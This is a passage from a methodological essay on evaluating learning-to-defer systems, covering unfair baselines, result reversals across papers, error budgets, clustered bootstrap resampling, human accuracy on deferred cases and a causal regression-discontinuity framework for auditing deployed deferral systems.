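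Their new loss beat differentiable triage by an average of 2.6 points on the nine human-labelled tasks, and their version of the Madras loss by 2.9. Its average gain over a confidence threshold was only 0.3 points, so the two did about equally well. A reader who saw only the first two comparisons would greatly overestimate what the new loss adds.

Mozannar and Sontag also had to adapt the Madras loss in 2020, because it requires the expert to give probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they set the expert's loss to almost zero for a right answer and 2.3 for a wrong one. As the classifier memorised the training images, its loss fell towards zero, so the rejector learned never to defer. For k from 1 to 7, this baseline scored 90.40%, about the same as a classifier alone. The 6.7-point lead over it at k = 7 is therefore not evidence of which method defers better. Mozannar and Sontag explain the failure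 in detail, use the best system from the middle of training where one existed, and suggest that training the classifier and rejector on different data might help. They also found that the original paper's description of one parameter did not match its code, which can make a baseline hard to reproduce fairly.

Giving every method the same settings does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a learning rate that suits one loss may suit another badly. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training epochs for all methods to make the comparison fair. Montreuil and colleagues state explicitly that they did not separately tune the optimiser settings for an older two-stage method. On Fashion-MNIST, that method scored 4.3 to 5.2 points lower than the two-stage version of their own method. It also scored slightly lower than its own classifier would have without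 deferring, so most of the gap comes from a rejector that did not work under these settings.

On CIFAR-10H, the same researchers trained their new loss with ten times as much weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small) as the other methods, and they disclose both values. The gains there are so small that it would be worth trying both values for every method. On Fashion-MNIST, they did check the effect of one such difference, the layout of the final layer. Changing it affected accuracy much less than changing the loss did, so it can't be the main explanation for that gain.

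Unequal treatment can also work against learned deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner selected the uncertainty models by how well they detected glaucoma at a low rate of false alarms, but selected the learned models by validation loss. The first criterion is closer to what they later measured, so it may have given the uncertainty models an advantage.

### One comparison in two papers

The comparison between the 2020 loss and a confidence comparison appears in both the 2020 paper and the 2023 benchmark. On CIFAR-10H, a lead of 1.2 points became a deficit of 0.8. On hate speech, a lead of 0.5 also became a deficit of 0.8. Several things changed between the experiments:

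| | CIFAR-10H, 2020 | CIFAR-10H, 2023 | Hate speech, 2020 | Hate speech, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Trained on 50,000 images without human answers | Pretrained wide residual network | Convolutional network on word vectors | Small network on sentence vectors from a language model |
| Cases with expert answers for training | 5,000, plus predicted expert errors for 50,000 | 7,000 | 14,900 | 17,300 |
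| Test cases | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,400 | 5,000 |
| Splits | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert | Recorded answers, one drawn per image | Recorded answers | Simulated, 75% or 90% accurate by dialect | A random annotator |
| 2020 loss | 96.3% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| Confidence comparison | 95.1% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 92.1% |

On CIFAR-10H, the difference between the methods changed by 2.0 points, of which 1.7 came from the confidence comparison's improvement and 0.3 from the 2020 loss's slightly lower score. The confidence comparison most likely improved because it had a better classifier in 2023, although the experiments don't isolate this cause. The predicted expert errors can explain only a little of the change, since the simpler version of the joint system scored 96.0% without them in 2020.

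On hate speech, the 2020 loss accounts for most of the change. The accuracies from the two years are hard to compare, though, because the 2020 result used a simulated expert that was weaker on some dialects, while the 2023 result used ordinary annotators.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole reversal on CIFAR-10H. The corrected standard error was about 0.49 points for the 2020 gain and about 0.39 for the 2023 gain, the latter calculated from 2,000 test images and 3% disagreement. The two gains are therefore 3.2 standard errors apart. This rough calculation ignores variation in training and the overlap between the papers' test images. The result suggests that the gain depended on the set-up, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

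An unfamiliar or careless reimplementation is also unlikely, because Mozannar and Sontag both co-wrote the 2023 benchmark, which used their own 2020 code. Tuning is a more plausible factor. Their 2020 guide for practitioners recommends choosing both α and a deferral threshold on validation data. The 2023 paper lists four values of α for this baseline but no threshold, while the new loss and the confidence-threshold method both had tuned thresholds.

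On CIFAR-10 with an expert who knows five classes, the 2020 loss's lead over the confidence comparison instead grew from about 1 point to 16.4, mainly because the confidence comparison did so badly in 2023. Across the two papers' tables of system accuracy, that loss's lead over this type of baseline therefore ranges from −3.6 points, on the noisiest ImageNet-16H photographs, to 16.4 points.

The 2026 experiments add another reversal. When Montreuil and colleagues train with their new loss in two stages, the method is essentially a confidence comparison, with one network for the classes and another for the experts. On Fashion-MNIST with simulated specialists, it scored about 95.5%, while the 2020 loss, extended to several experts and also using separate networks, scored 93.0% to 93.4%. The older loss rewards every correct expert separately, which is an additional problem when there are several,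 so this result does not establish how the two methods compare with a single expert.

The 2026 CIFAR-10H results also show a smaller benefit for the 2020 loss than the original paper reported. A system trained with that loss beat always asking a person by 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 points in 2020. The 2026 classifier used frozen features and was only 89% accurate, so it could improve on a person in fewer cases.

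Rankings can also reverse between datasets within one paper. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* compares its method with a simpler one that predicts whether the classifier or the expert will be right. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. The simpler method performed best on CIFAR-100 when most classes had few training examples, and on skin images with a specialised expert, but it failed badly on tissue images with a specialised expert. An evaluation on only one of these datasets could have favoured either method, depending on the dataset.

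### Results that never appear

Publication bias arises when results that favour a new method are more likely to be written up by researchers or accepted by journals and conferences. Suppose many teams test methods whose true gain is zero, with a standard error of 0.8 points, and only positive results are published. The average published gain would be 0.64 points. If the true gain were 0.3 points, the published average would be 0.76. A reader would have trouble telling a useless method from a slightly useful one, even with many papers.

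None of the deferral papers compared above measures this bias. Measuring it would require a record of the experiments researchers planned or ran, including unpublished ones. Unfavourable results do sometimes appear, most clearly in the 2023 benchmark, where Mozannar and Sontag's own earlier loss did worse than a simple baseline. The glaucoma study is weaker evidence of openness to negative results because its finding, though unfavourable to learned deferral, supports the hypothesis that Wundram and Baumgartner set out to test.

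Audits in other areas of machine learning provide indirect evidence that published gains can disappear against better baselines. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural recommendation algorithms from leading conferences. Seven were reproducible with reasonable effort, and simple methods often outperformed six of those. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) found that a standard older type of network, carefully tuned, beat newer designs. These audits are several years old and don't show how common the problem is in deferral research, but the confidence comparison's improvement on CIFAR-10H fits the same pattern.

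A new loss can still be worth publishing without a gain in accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. It may come with a stronger guarantee or repair a known failure. The 2023 loss does both. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct label and r the probability that it gives to deferring. When the expert is right, the two losses are:

- 2020 loss: −log q − log r
- 2023 loss: −2 log(q + r)

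The 2020 loss is lowest when q and r are both one half, so it keeps training the classifier on cases that it could defer. The 2023 loss reaches zero whenever q and r add up to one, so the model can predict the label or defer without a penalty. It can therefore find a perfect pair of simple models on artificial data where the 2020 loss fails. This advantage doesn't depend on a difference of a fraction of a point on CIFAR-10H.

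On real data, however, Mozannar and colleagues mixed their loss with an ordinary classification loss and tuned the proportion, and they note that the mixture no longer has the theoretical guarantee. The 2020 loss also achieved its best results on artificial data and CIFAR-10 with values of α that its theorem doesn't cover.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues described finding a loss with both kinds of guarantee as an open problem. One of the two learned methods in the glaucoma study uses a later loss that has both, but its accuracy on the images it kept still began to fall well before it had deferred half of all the images. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes that training fully minimises the loss over the whole population of cases.

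## How to design an estimate that can be trusted

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making the important choices before they see any test results. The steps below are for planning a study of joint training for the hospital in the X-ray example, but they apply to any comparison of two deferral systems.

### The question and the smallest useful gain

"Does joint training help?" is too vague to test. A more precise question names the two systems, the operating point, the cases and the experts:

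*At 70% coverage, how many more of the hospital's future X-rays would a jointly trained team get right than a separately trained classifier with a confidence comparison, if the expert is a random radiologist from the department?*

Researchers need test patients who resemble future patients, ideally the most recent ones, to answer a question about future X-rays. If the question is about a radiologist chosen at random, they need answers from several radiologists. Comparing both systems at the same coverage gives them the same amount of the radiologists' time. If the hospital can change that amount, fixing the fee and comparing total loss makes more sense, because each system can then defer as often as is worthwhile.

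The plan also needs one primary measure and the smallest gain that would matter. Suppose the department reads 50,000 X-rays a year, so a gain of 1 percentage point prevents 500 errors. The department decides that a smaller gain would not justify collecting the radiologists' answers that joint training requires. The study can then be useful even if it finds no significant difference. An interval from −0.4 to +0.8 points would rule out a worthwhile gain, even though it would not show which system is better. An interval from −2 to +4 points would leave open both which system is better and whether the gain is worthwhile.

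Researchers can register these decisions publicly before collecting data, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) did in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a study of clinicians working with an AI. Registration also lets readers see later changes. As the paper discloses, its registered primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy, but its main text reports treatment decisions and its appendix covers diagnoses.

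### A fair comparison

Both systems should use the same pretrained network and the same number of tuning trials. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a comparison of methods for learning decision rules from recorded data, tuning substantially improved published baselines and changed their ranking.

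Giving both systems the same data is harder when only some images have a radiologist's answer. Suppose 50,000 images have correct labels and 5,000 of them also have a radiologist's answer. Restricting the separately trained classifier to those 5,000 would favour joint training. Each method should be trained on all the data it can use.

Researchers should then set every threshold on validation data and keep it fixed. With 1,000 validation images, a threshold chosen for 70% coverage will typically miss that target by about 1.4 points on new images. If the expert is 10 points more accurate than the classifier on borderline images, deferring an extra 1.4% of images raises accuracy by 0.14 points. That is a substantial part of a half-point gain, so researchers should report the coverage each system actually reached.

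Every results table should include three simple policies, since they need almost no extra work. In the X-ray example, always asking the radiologist gives 87.0% accuracy, and never asking gives 90.0%. Deferring a random 30% of images gives 0.7 × 90.0 + 0.3 × 87.0 = 89.1% on average. If the team's accuracy doesn't beat all three, its rejector is not useful at that coverage.

### Seeds and expert draws

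Researchers can measure how much the result depends on the training seed and on the expert's answers by training each method with every combination of seed and expert draw. Five seeds and five draws give 25 trained systems per method. Both methods should use the same seeds, draws and data splits, so that some of the random variation cancels when researchers subtract one accuracy from the other.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives a formula for the benefit of sharing seeds. If two methods have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across seeds, and their results have correlation ρ, then:

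variance of the difference for one seed = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

If each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.42 points when their correlation ρ is 0 and 0.30 when it is 0.5. In Sharma's economic simulator, most of the correlations were above 0.9. They may be much lower for two networks trained with different losses, which can diverge soon after starting from the same weights. Sharing seeds is still sensible because it takes no extra work and increases the variance of the difference only if the correlation is negative.

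Three seeds are too few to establish a small gain. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) advises researchers with three seeds and a gain of one or two points to expect a careful analysis to find the evidence too weak. If two methods are equally good, each has an even chance of scoring higher on any given seed, so the same method will score higher on all three seeds a quarter of the time. With five seeds, this happens one time in 16. It takes six seeds to bring the probability below 5%, to 1 in 32.

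Crossing five seeds with five draws shows where the variation comes from. Giving each of the 25 training runs its own seed and draw produces a more precise estimate, because it averages over 25 of each instead of five. A small crossed experiment followed by a larger uncrossed one would both show the sources of variation and give a more precise estimate. If each draw requires new answers from real people, crossing becomes more attractive because it reuses those answers.

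Much of the variation between draws can also be removed without any training. Each image in CIFAR-10H has about 51 recorded answers, so researchers can score a deferred test image by the fraction of answers that are right. If 48 of 51 are right, the image counts as 0.94 of a correct answer, which is the expected accuracy of a random annotator on that image. Draws still matter in training, where the rejector learns from individual answers.

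### A full error budget

Suppose the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs and 0.2 points across draws, and that the systems disagree on 6% of cases. Adding the variances, each divided by its number of repetitions, gives the following budget for five runs and five draws, in squared percentage points:

| Source | Calculation | 10,000 test cases | 240 test cases |
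|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0.3²/5 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Expert draws | 0.2²/5 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Test cases | 600/number of cases | 0.060 | 2.500 |
| **Total variance** | | **0.086** | **2.526** |
| **Standard error** | Square root of the total | **0.29 points** | **1.59 points** |
| **95% interval** | 1.96 standard errors | **±0.6 points** | **±3.1 points** |

The 600 is 6% converted to squared percentage points (0.06 × 100²). With 10,000 cases, the study has a good chance of detecting a gain of about 0.8 points, which is enough for a hospital interested in gains of 1 point. With 240 cases, it could reliably detect only gains of about 4.5 points or more.

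The next table shows how the 95% interval changes when researchers double one part of the study:

| Test cases | Original plan | Twice the runs | Twice the draws | Twice the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | ±3.12 | ±3.11 | ±3.11 | ±2.21 |
| 2,000 | ±1.12 | ±1.10 | ±1.11 | ±0.82 |
| 10,000 | ±0.57 | ±0.54 | ±0.56 | ±0.46 |
| 100,000 | ±0.35 | ±0.30 | ±0.33 | ±0.33 |

More test cases help most in the first three rows. With 240 cases, doubling the number of runs narrows the interval by less than a hundredth of a point. Extra runs become more useful than extra cases only above about 33,000 cases, where the two variances are equal. Without more runs and draws, the interval cannot get narrower than about ±0.3 points.

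The best number of test cases per run also depends on the costs of training and labelling. If training both methods once costs as much as labelling c test cases, the most efficient study has about 82 × √c test cases per run, where 82 is the ratio of the two standard deviations (√600/0.3). For c = 100, this gives about 820 cases per run, or 4,100 for five runs.

To detect a gain of half a point, a study with five runs and five draws would need about 102,000 test cases. With 20 runs and 20 draws, it would need about 24,000. Detecting small gains therefore takes more runs, draws and test cases, and most existing datasets with human answers are too small for this. With CIFAR-10H, researchers can at least test on all 10,000 images by dividing them into five parts and training five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. The five systems share most of their training images, so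 their results are not fully independent.

### Resampling cases, runs and annotators

The error budget is a planning tool. Once the results are in, a bootstrap can estimate their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the original data.

The original dataset has one row for each combination of case, run and annotator, scored +1, −1 or 0 as in any paired comparison. To build a new dataset from 10,000 cases, researchers draw 10,000 at random with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. They do the same separately for the runs and the annotators. If a case is drawn twice, a run three times and an annotator once, their row counts 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes the same multiplication for people responding to a list of words. The average of all the rows in the new dataset is one estimate of the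 gain. Researchers repeat the process several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the estimates forms the interval.

Drawing individual rows instead would make the interval far too narrow. With 10,000 cases, five runs and five annotators who each label every case, the dataset has 250,000 rows. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about ±0.1 points, roughly a sixth of the width in the error budget.

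Owen (2007) explains why in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*. An effect shared by many rows, such as one annotator's carelessness, does not average out over those rows. CIFAR-10H has 200 answers per worker, so a bootstrap that draws single answers would underestimate how much differences between workers add to the variance of average human accuracy by a factor of about 200. The factor is about 51 for differences between images. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem in comparisons of machine-learning models, where ignoring that annotators rate many items made p-values much too small.

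Drawing cases and annotators separately approximately corrects this. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap of this general kind can be exact. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the method to three or more factors and showed that it overstates some parts of the variance. It counts effects specific to one case in one run about three times instead of once, and effects specific to a combination of case, run and annotator about seven times. These effects usually contribute little to the total variance, so the interval is only slightly too wide.

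With very few runs, resampling instead understates the variance between them, by 20% on average for five runs. The guarantees in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) apply as the number of groups grows, so with five runs it is safer to resample only the cases and annotators, then add the run variance from the formula. Similarly, no resampling method can estimate the differences between radiologists well in a study with only three.

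### Pooling several datasets

Results from several datasets can show whether a gain is general, but tasks that share images are not separate datasets. The four noise levels of ImageNet-16H use the same photographs, so a photograph that favours one method at one noise level may favour it at the others. If the gains on four such tasks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as an average over 1.6 independent tasks.

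The simplest solution is to average the tasks within each dataset first. In a bootstrap, researchers should draw each photograph together with its results at all noise levels.

In the 2023 benchmark of Mozannar and colleagues, the new loss's mean gain over the confidence comparison is 0.3 points if all nine tasks count as independent (95% interval −0.2 to 0.8). Averaging the tasks within each of the five datasets first lowers the mean gain to 0.1 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.7). Both intervals include zero, but only the five-dataset calculation reflects how much independent evidence there is.

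This calculation gives every dataset the same weight, although some are much larger than others. A meta-analysis usually weights each result by 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of the gain on that dataset and τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between datasets. Suppose one dataset has a standard error of 0.3 points and another 1.6. If the true gain were the same everywhere (τ = 0), the first would get about 28 times as much weight as the second. With τ = 0.5, it would get about eight times as much, because even a precise result describes only one dataset. Five datasets are too few to estimate τ well, so the equal-weight result is a useful check.

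### What researchers would need to release

Most deferral papers do not contain enough information for such a meta-analysis. The best solution is a file with one row per test case for every method, seed and draw, containing:

- an identifier for the case, and one for the patient or original image if several cases share it
- the correct label and how the researchers obtained it
- the classifier's answer and confidence, including on deferred cases
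- the rejector's score and decision
- every recorded human answer, including on cases the classifier kept, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator

With this file, anyone could calculate the gain at another coverage or fee, count discordant cases and run the bootstrap. Two methods with 25 trained systems each, all tested on 10,000 cases, would produce only 500,000 rows.

Researchers often discard annotator identifiers, although keeping them takes almost no effort. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, could not use two of its four datasets because the identifiers were missing. *JumpStart* goes further than releasing answers by providing trained policies, scores, settings and code, so that others can re-evaluate the baselines when testing standards change.

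If a hospital cannot share answers about individual patients, a paper can still report, for each pair of methods, how many cases only the first method got right and how many only the second got right, so that others can calculate standard errors. Papers should also list every task and setting the researchers tried, because a meta-analysis of selected results can be precise but wrong.

### What replaying recorded answers assumes

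Even a precise estimate from recorded answers assumes that people would answer a deferred case as they did when labelling the dataset. In practice, they may know that a model found the case difficult, and they see a different mix of cases.

The effect on the team is easy to calculate:

change in system accuracy = share of cases deferred × change in the expert's accuracy on them

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people's accuracy depends on what they know about an AI's deferral. Its 198 participants judged whether wildlife-camera photographs contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, with one of four messages. Accuracy was 58.4% when participants learned nothing about the AI's decision and 61.9% when they learned only that it had deferred. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy,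 mainly because people followed it when it was wrong.

The system in this study deferred only 1% of photographs, so a change of 3.5 points in human accuracy would alter system accuracy by 0.035 points. If the system deferred 30%, the same change would alter it by about 1 point, which is as large as many published gains. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the effect to have the same direction for other tasks or more expert participants.

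The study by Jabbour and colleagues found a harmful effect. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. When the AI withheld a prediction, it told the clinician that it was deferring. On the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Patients wrongly left untreated | Patients wrongly treated |
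|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI showing its predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The last two columns show the share of patients who did not get a treatment they needed and the share who got one they didn't need. Deferral avoided the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. The 7-point difference in accuracy between deferral and no AI was not significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent.

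This experiment differs from ordinary deferral because the AI still showed its other predictions for the same patient. Every clinician also completed the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

The mix of deferred cases can affect people's accuracy even if they know nothing about the model. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Average accuracy was 75% when half the images were smooth, but 65% or 66% when one class made up 90% of them. People did worse on the common class, possibly because they doubted that the same answer could be right so many times in a row.

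That 90% share is realistic for some of the systems in the paper, which the researchers had trained on few examples of one class. It is much less so for their chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the systems deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test set had the same proportion as the training set, collapsed lungs would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred images, and the radiologist would have received a more balanced mix than the original data.

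The replay assumption is less of a problem when comparing two deferral systems at the same coverage. If people become 3 points less accurate on the deferred cases of both systems, the difference between the systems stays the same. That difference changes if the systems defer different kinds of cases, which joint training may cause. The assumption is more of a problem when comparing a deferral system with one that never asks a person, because only the deferral system's result depends on human accuracy.

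The best check is a small live experiment. Researchers can take the cases each system defers and randomly assign them to be shown to people in one of two ways, either as deferred cases, in the mix that system would produce, or as part of ordinary work. They can then use the difference in accuracy between the two conditions to correct the estimate from recorded answers.

### A causal framework for deferral

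Once a deferral system is in use, the recorded answers may be incomplete, because people see only the deferred cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows what can still be learned. In its framework, each case has two potential results, one if the model answers and one if the person does, and the effect of deferring the case is the difference between them. The paper distinguishes two situations, depending on which answers are available.

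**The model's answers are available for every case.** This is common, since running the model on a deferred case usually costs little. Both answers are then available for every deferred case, and the average effect of deferral is:

effect on deferred cases = human accuracy on deferred cases − model accuracy on deferred cases

In the X-ray example, the radiologist got 254 of the 300 deferred images right, while the team's own classifier would have got 164 right. The effect is 90/300, or 30 percentage points. Multiplying this effect by the share of images deferred, 30%, gives the team's gain over its classifier, 9 points.

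The effect has the same weakness as that comparison, because joint training may have made the classifier bad at the images it defers. The effect measures only how much worse this particular system would be if it stopped deferring.

**The model's answers are available only for the cases it kept.** This can happen when an outside auditor examines a system whose owner will not share the other answers. No case then has both a human answer and a model answer. Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. These cases have almost the same rejector score, so they should be about equally difficult, but people answered one group and the model answered the other.

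Suppose a hospital defers cases above a threshold to people, who are right on 88% of cases just above it, while the model is right on 85% of cases just below it. Deferring a borderline case raises its chance of a correct answer by 3 points, so the hospital should defer slightly more if consultations are free. At the best threshold, the difference is close to zero because it no longer matters who gets the borderline cases. This method doesn't measure the benefit of deferring cases far from the threshold, which may be much larger.

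It requires that accuracy would not jump at the threshold if the same person or model answered on both sides. Researchers cannot prove this, but Palomba and colleagues describe three ways to find problems:

- The number of cases should not jump at the threshold, which could mean that someone manipulated the scores.
- Characteristics that deferral cannot affect, such as a patient's age, should be similar on both sides.
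- The same analysis at a false threshold should normally find no effect.

In a working system, this method uses answers from people who knew the cases were deferred, so it does not depend on replaying old labels. But it assumes that the result for one case is unaffected by which other cases the system defers, and the galaxy experiment gives reason to doubt this.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on one artificial and four human-labelled datasets, still using recorded answers. The table shows the effect on deferred cases for the most accurate system on each dataset. The last column is that effect multiplied by the target share of deferred cases, so it is approximate.

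| Dataset | Coverage | Effect on deferred cases (points) | Gain over all cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Artificial data | 90% | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10H | 90% | 26.5 | 2.7 |
| Hate speech | 0% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Hate speech | 90% | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 80% | 20.9 | 4.2 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 90% | 9.6 | 1.0 |

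The effect on deferred cases measures how well the system chooses which cases to defer, while the gain over all cases measures how much that choice improves the overall result. On CIFAR-10H, the effect on deferred cases grew 14-fold as the system became more selective, but the gain over all cases rose by less than a point. On the artificial data, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

The fairest reading of the Galaxy Zoo result is that the benefit of deferral over full automation is uncertain. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation, which is too strong. They corrected for 665 tests, so a result had to be about 4 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual 2. Before this correction, the effect at 90% coverage had a p-value of 0.036, which corresponds to an interval from about 0.6 to 18.6 points. It would have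 been significant if it had been the single primary test, fixed in advance, but the researchers had not chosen one.

They also conclude that deferral on the X-ray task benefits male patients but not female patients, because only the effect for men was significant. To support this, they would need to test the difference between the two effects directly. The effect for women was also positive, and each group is small, since there are fewer than 900 test X-rays in total.

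The comparisons at the threshold worked well on the artificial data. The effect was −35.6 points at 20% coverage, where the system deferred too much, and +48.5 points at 60%, where it deferred too little. It was not significant at 40% and 50%, where system accuracy was highest. On the human-labelled datasets, most effects were not significant. One exception was an effect of 34.8 points on hate speech at 90% coverage, for the system trained with the loss from Mozannar and colleagues (2023).

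Small test sets explain much of this. If about 90 X-rays lie close to the threshold on each side and accuracy is around 90%, the difference in accuracy between the sides has a standard error of 4.5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,800 such X-rays on each side. A benchmark of this size doesn't have that many, but a hospital could collect them over time by logging the rejector's score for every X-ray.

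All these intervals come from one split and one trained version of each system. Palomba and colleagues chose this because an organisation evaluating a system it already uses needs to know how well that version works. To support a claim about a training method, the study would also have to include the variation between runs.
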